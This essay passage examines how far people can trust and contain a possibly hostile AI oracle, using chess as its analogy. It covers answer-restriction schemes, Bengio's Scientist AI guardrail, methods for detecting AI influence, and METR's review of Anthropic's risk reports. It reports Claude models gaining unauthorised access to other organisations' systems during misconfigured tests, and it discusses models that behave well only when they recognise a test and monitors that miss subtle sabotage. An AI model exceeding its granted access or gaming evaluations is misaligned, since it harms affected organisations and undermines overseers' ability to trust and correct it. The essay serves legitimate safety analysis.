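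A player could shorten the list further. Suppose a player has found three reasonable moves, with expected scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, and would otherwise pick one at random, for an average of 0.483. Letting an oracle choose raises the expected score by 0.067 if the oracle is friendly and lowers it by 0.083 if it is hostile. In the earlier even position, where the player followed any advice at all, the gain and the loss were both 0.45. By the threshold formula, the player still needs to be about 56% sure the oracle is friendly, but trusting a hostile one now lowers the expected score by less than a fifth as much.

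The list matters more when acting on one of the answers would be catastrophic. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the gain, the advisee must be 99.9% sure of the oracle. If removing the catastrophic answer from the list reduces the worst possible loss to the size of the gain, 50% is enough.

This assumes that people can tell which answers are safe, and the evidence from chess gives reason to doubt that. A player might well approve the pawn push to h4, though its consequences may not appear for twenty or thirty moves. The method suits decisions whose worst outcome is obvious in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund, where a bad choice presumably wastes one grant. They suggest funding the oracle's choice and another picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

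Answers that are safe individually may also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but who need a 10-bit answer and get half of it from each of two oracles. Nobody has approved the combined message. The shortest possible checkmate in chess shows the same problem. White can open by pushing the f-pawn one square or the g-pawn two squares, and neither move is fatal alone. If White plays both in the first two moves, Black can checkmate with the queen on move two.

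Armstrong and O'Rourke want people to grade each answer before asking the next question, and want an oracle that maximizes only its reward for the current answer. A chess player can't grade each move this way, because the result comes only at the end of the game. Someone who consults an engine on every move of a 40-move game can receive about 200 bits of advice before there is any outcome to check.

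### Training an oracle without goals

The designs discussed so far restrict an oracle that may already have goals. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed training one that has none, which they call Scientist AI. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The main product so far is a formal safety case, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

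The core of the design is a Predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Before training, the developers label measurements and proven results as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that somebody made. The Predictor should then learn to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without imitating it.

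Training rewards the Predictor only for how well its probabilities fit this fixed set of data, not for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely serious harm is if the system releases the answer than if it withholds it. If the added risk is too high, the system gives no answer.

The safety argument is that few of the Predictors that training could produce would cause a disaster despite the guardrail, and nothing in the training favours those few. To cause one, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a crude illustration, if a disaster required 100 independent errors in particular directions, each with an even chance of occurring, all 100 would occur together about once in 10³⁰ cases, whereas two such errors would occur together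 once in four.

A single error can cause some harms, just as one misjudged position can lose a chess game. Bengio and colleagues restrict their result to dangers that need many coordinated errors, and they explicitly exclude honest mistakes. Their argument is therefore about whether the oracle has bad intentions, a doubt that ordinary chess engines never raised. It does not help with the problem faced by the tournament players in Lebanon, who had an honest adviser but could not tell its good answers from its bad ones.

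The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to mislead. It depends on a method for sorting facts from claims, but so far only the requirements for that method exist. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. It does not cover deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the Predictor to take actions, although LawZero is now working on such systems. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero staff member said they hope to build the method into other companies' models.

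*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to using Scientist AI to guard a more powerful system and proves that, under its assumptions, such a filter can't reliably block every harmful request. Bengio had already accepted in his 2025 proposal that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If the guard is that capable and probably costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system.

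A defender of confinement could point out that proof checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though they are far weaker than the AI that helped to find it. But a guard has to predict whether an action will cause harm, which is more like judging the push to h4 than checking a proof. The objection from chess is therefore strongest for the answers that people can least check themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) relies less on the Predictor, treating it as one layer in a wider system of safeguards. If an AI agent proposed a software patch, for example, the system would compare the Predictor's estimates of benefit and harm with fixed limits before allowing it.

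### Could anyone detect an oracle's influence?

If containment fails without anyone noticing, people might still hope to detect the oracle's influence in their decisions, as investigators look for an engine's influence in a player's moves. Regan's method needs a model of how people play without help, a large number of comparable decisions, and a way to grade them that everyone trusts, and few areas of life offer all three.

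In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied over 15 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They used word frequencies from before ChatGPT to predict how often each word should appear in 2024, and found that words such as "delves" had become far more common than expected. Most of these words were stylistic. The words that spread during Covid were mostly about the disease, so a new topic is a poor explanation for the later change.

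The gap between the actual and expected frequency of telltale words gives a minimum for AI use. If a group of these words would normally appear in 10% of abstracts but appears in 22%, at least 12% of abstracts contain one of the words because of AI, and AI may have helped with others that contain none. By this reasoning, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated, with a different statistical method, up to 22% for computer science by September 2024. Today's share is almost certainly higher.

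This detection is impressive, but it would reveal little about a hostile oracle. It estimates what share of millions of abstracts were written with AI help, without identifying which ones. It also detects changes in style, so it might not distinguish an AI that corrected an author's English from one that nudged the author towards a different conclusion. The baseline is also ageing, because nobody can collect new abstracts from a scientific community that has never seen AI text, and people who read a lot of it may start to write like it.

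Important decisions are also much rarer than abstracts. In the earlier calculation with one engine move per game, reaching a z-score of 5.00 took about 215 games, or roughly 4,800 decisions. A ministry with 50 comparable decisions a year would take almost a century to make that many. Ministries could pool their records, but only if their decisions were similar enough to compare.

The most serious gap is the missing referee. A chess investigator can use a strong engine to rate every move the same day. If no referee is stronger than the oracle, an investigator can still count how often people agreed with it, but can't tell whether they agreed because it influenced them or because it was right. The investigator also can't tell sabotage from an honest mistake, or recognise either before the damage appears. A second system of equal strength might help, though it could share the oracle's weaknesses,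 as several leading Go programs shared the one that Wang and colleagues found.

Even counting how often a person's choices match the oracle's advice depends on the oracle's honesty. In chess, investigators can rerun an engine to see what it would have played, because it evaluates a position the same way no matter who is asking. A hostile oracle could give the investigator a different answer from the one it gave the advisee. People would therefore need their own secure record of every message, which is easy to keep if the oracle is boxed but could not be reconstructed afterwards.

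Real outcomes can partly replace a referee if people randomise which decisions the oracle advises on. A funding agency could consult the oracle on half of its projects, chosen by lot, and decide the rest alone. If 60% of the advised projects succeeded and 50% of the others did, about 200 projects in each group would be enough to distinguish the difference from chance at two standard errors. The unadvised half would also show how people currently decide without help. But this test measures only the average effect of the advice, so an oracle that gave good advice on every ordinary project and sabotaged one crucial decision would still pass.

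### Present AI is not an oracle

People use the leading AI models of 2026 to answer questions, but also as agents that run code and operate other software to complete a task. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A person who asks an oracle for a plan can at least read it before acting on it, whereas an agent takes many of its steps before anyone has looked at them.

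Boxes also fail because people set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and they were online. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

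Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, and found an incident from January among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The models in these cases had left a written record of breaking into computers and had not tried to hide it. Subtly bad advice would be much harder to find in such a record, and the reviewer here was itself a Claude model.

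METR has also examined how well Anthropic can rule out misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its record would be as uninformative as the patient hostile oracle's.

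METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

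Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether its training simply taught it to do well on such tests.

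METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. That reason is getting weaker. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Limited ability would also be poor reassurance about an oracle, since people would consult one because it knew far more than they did.
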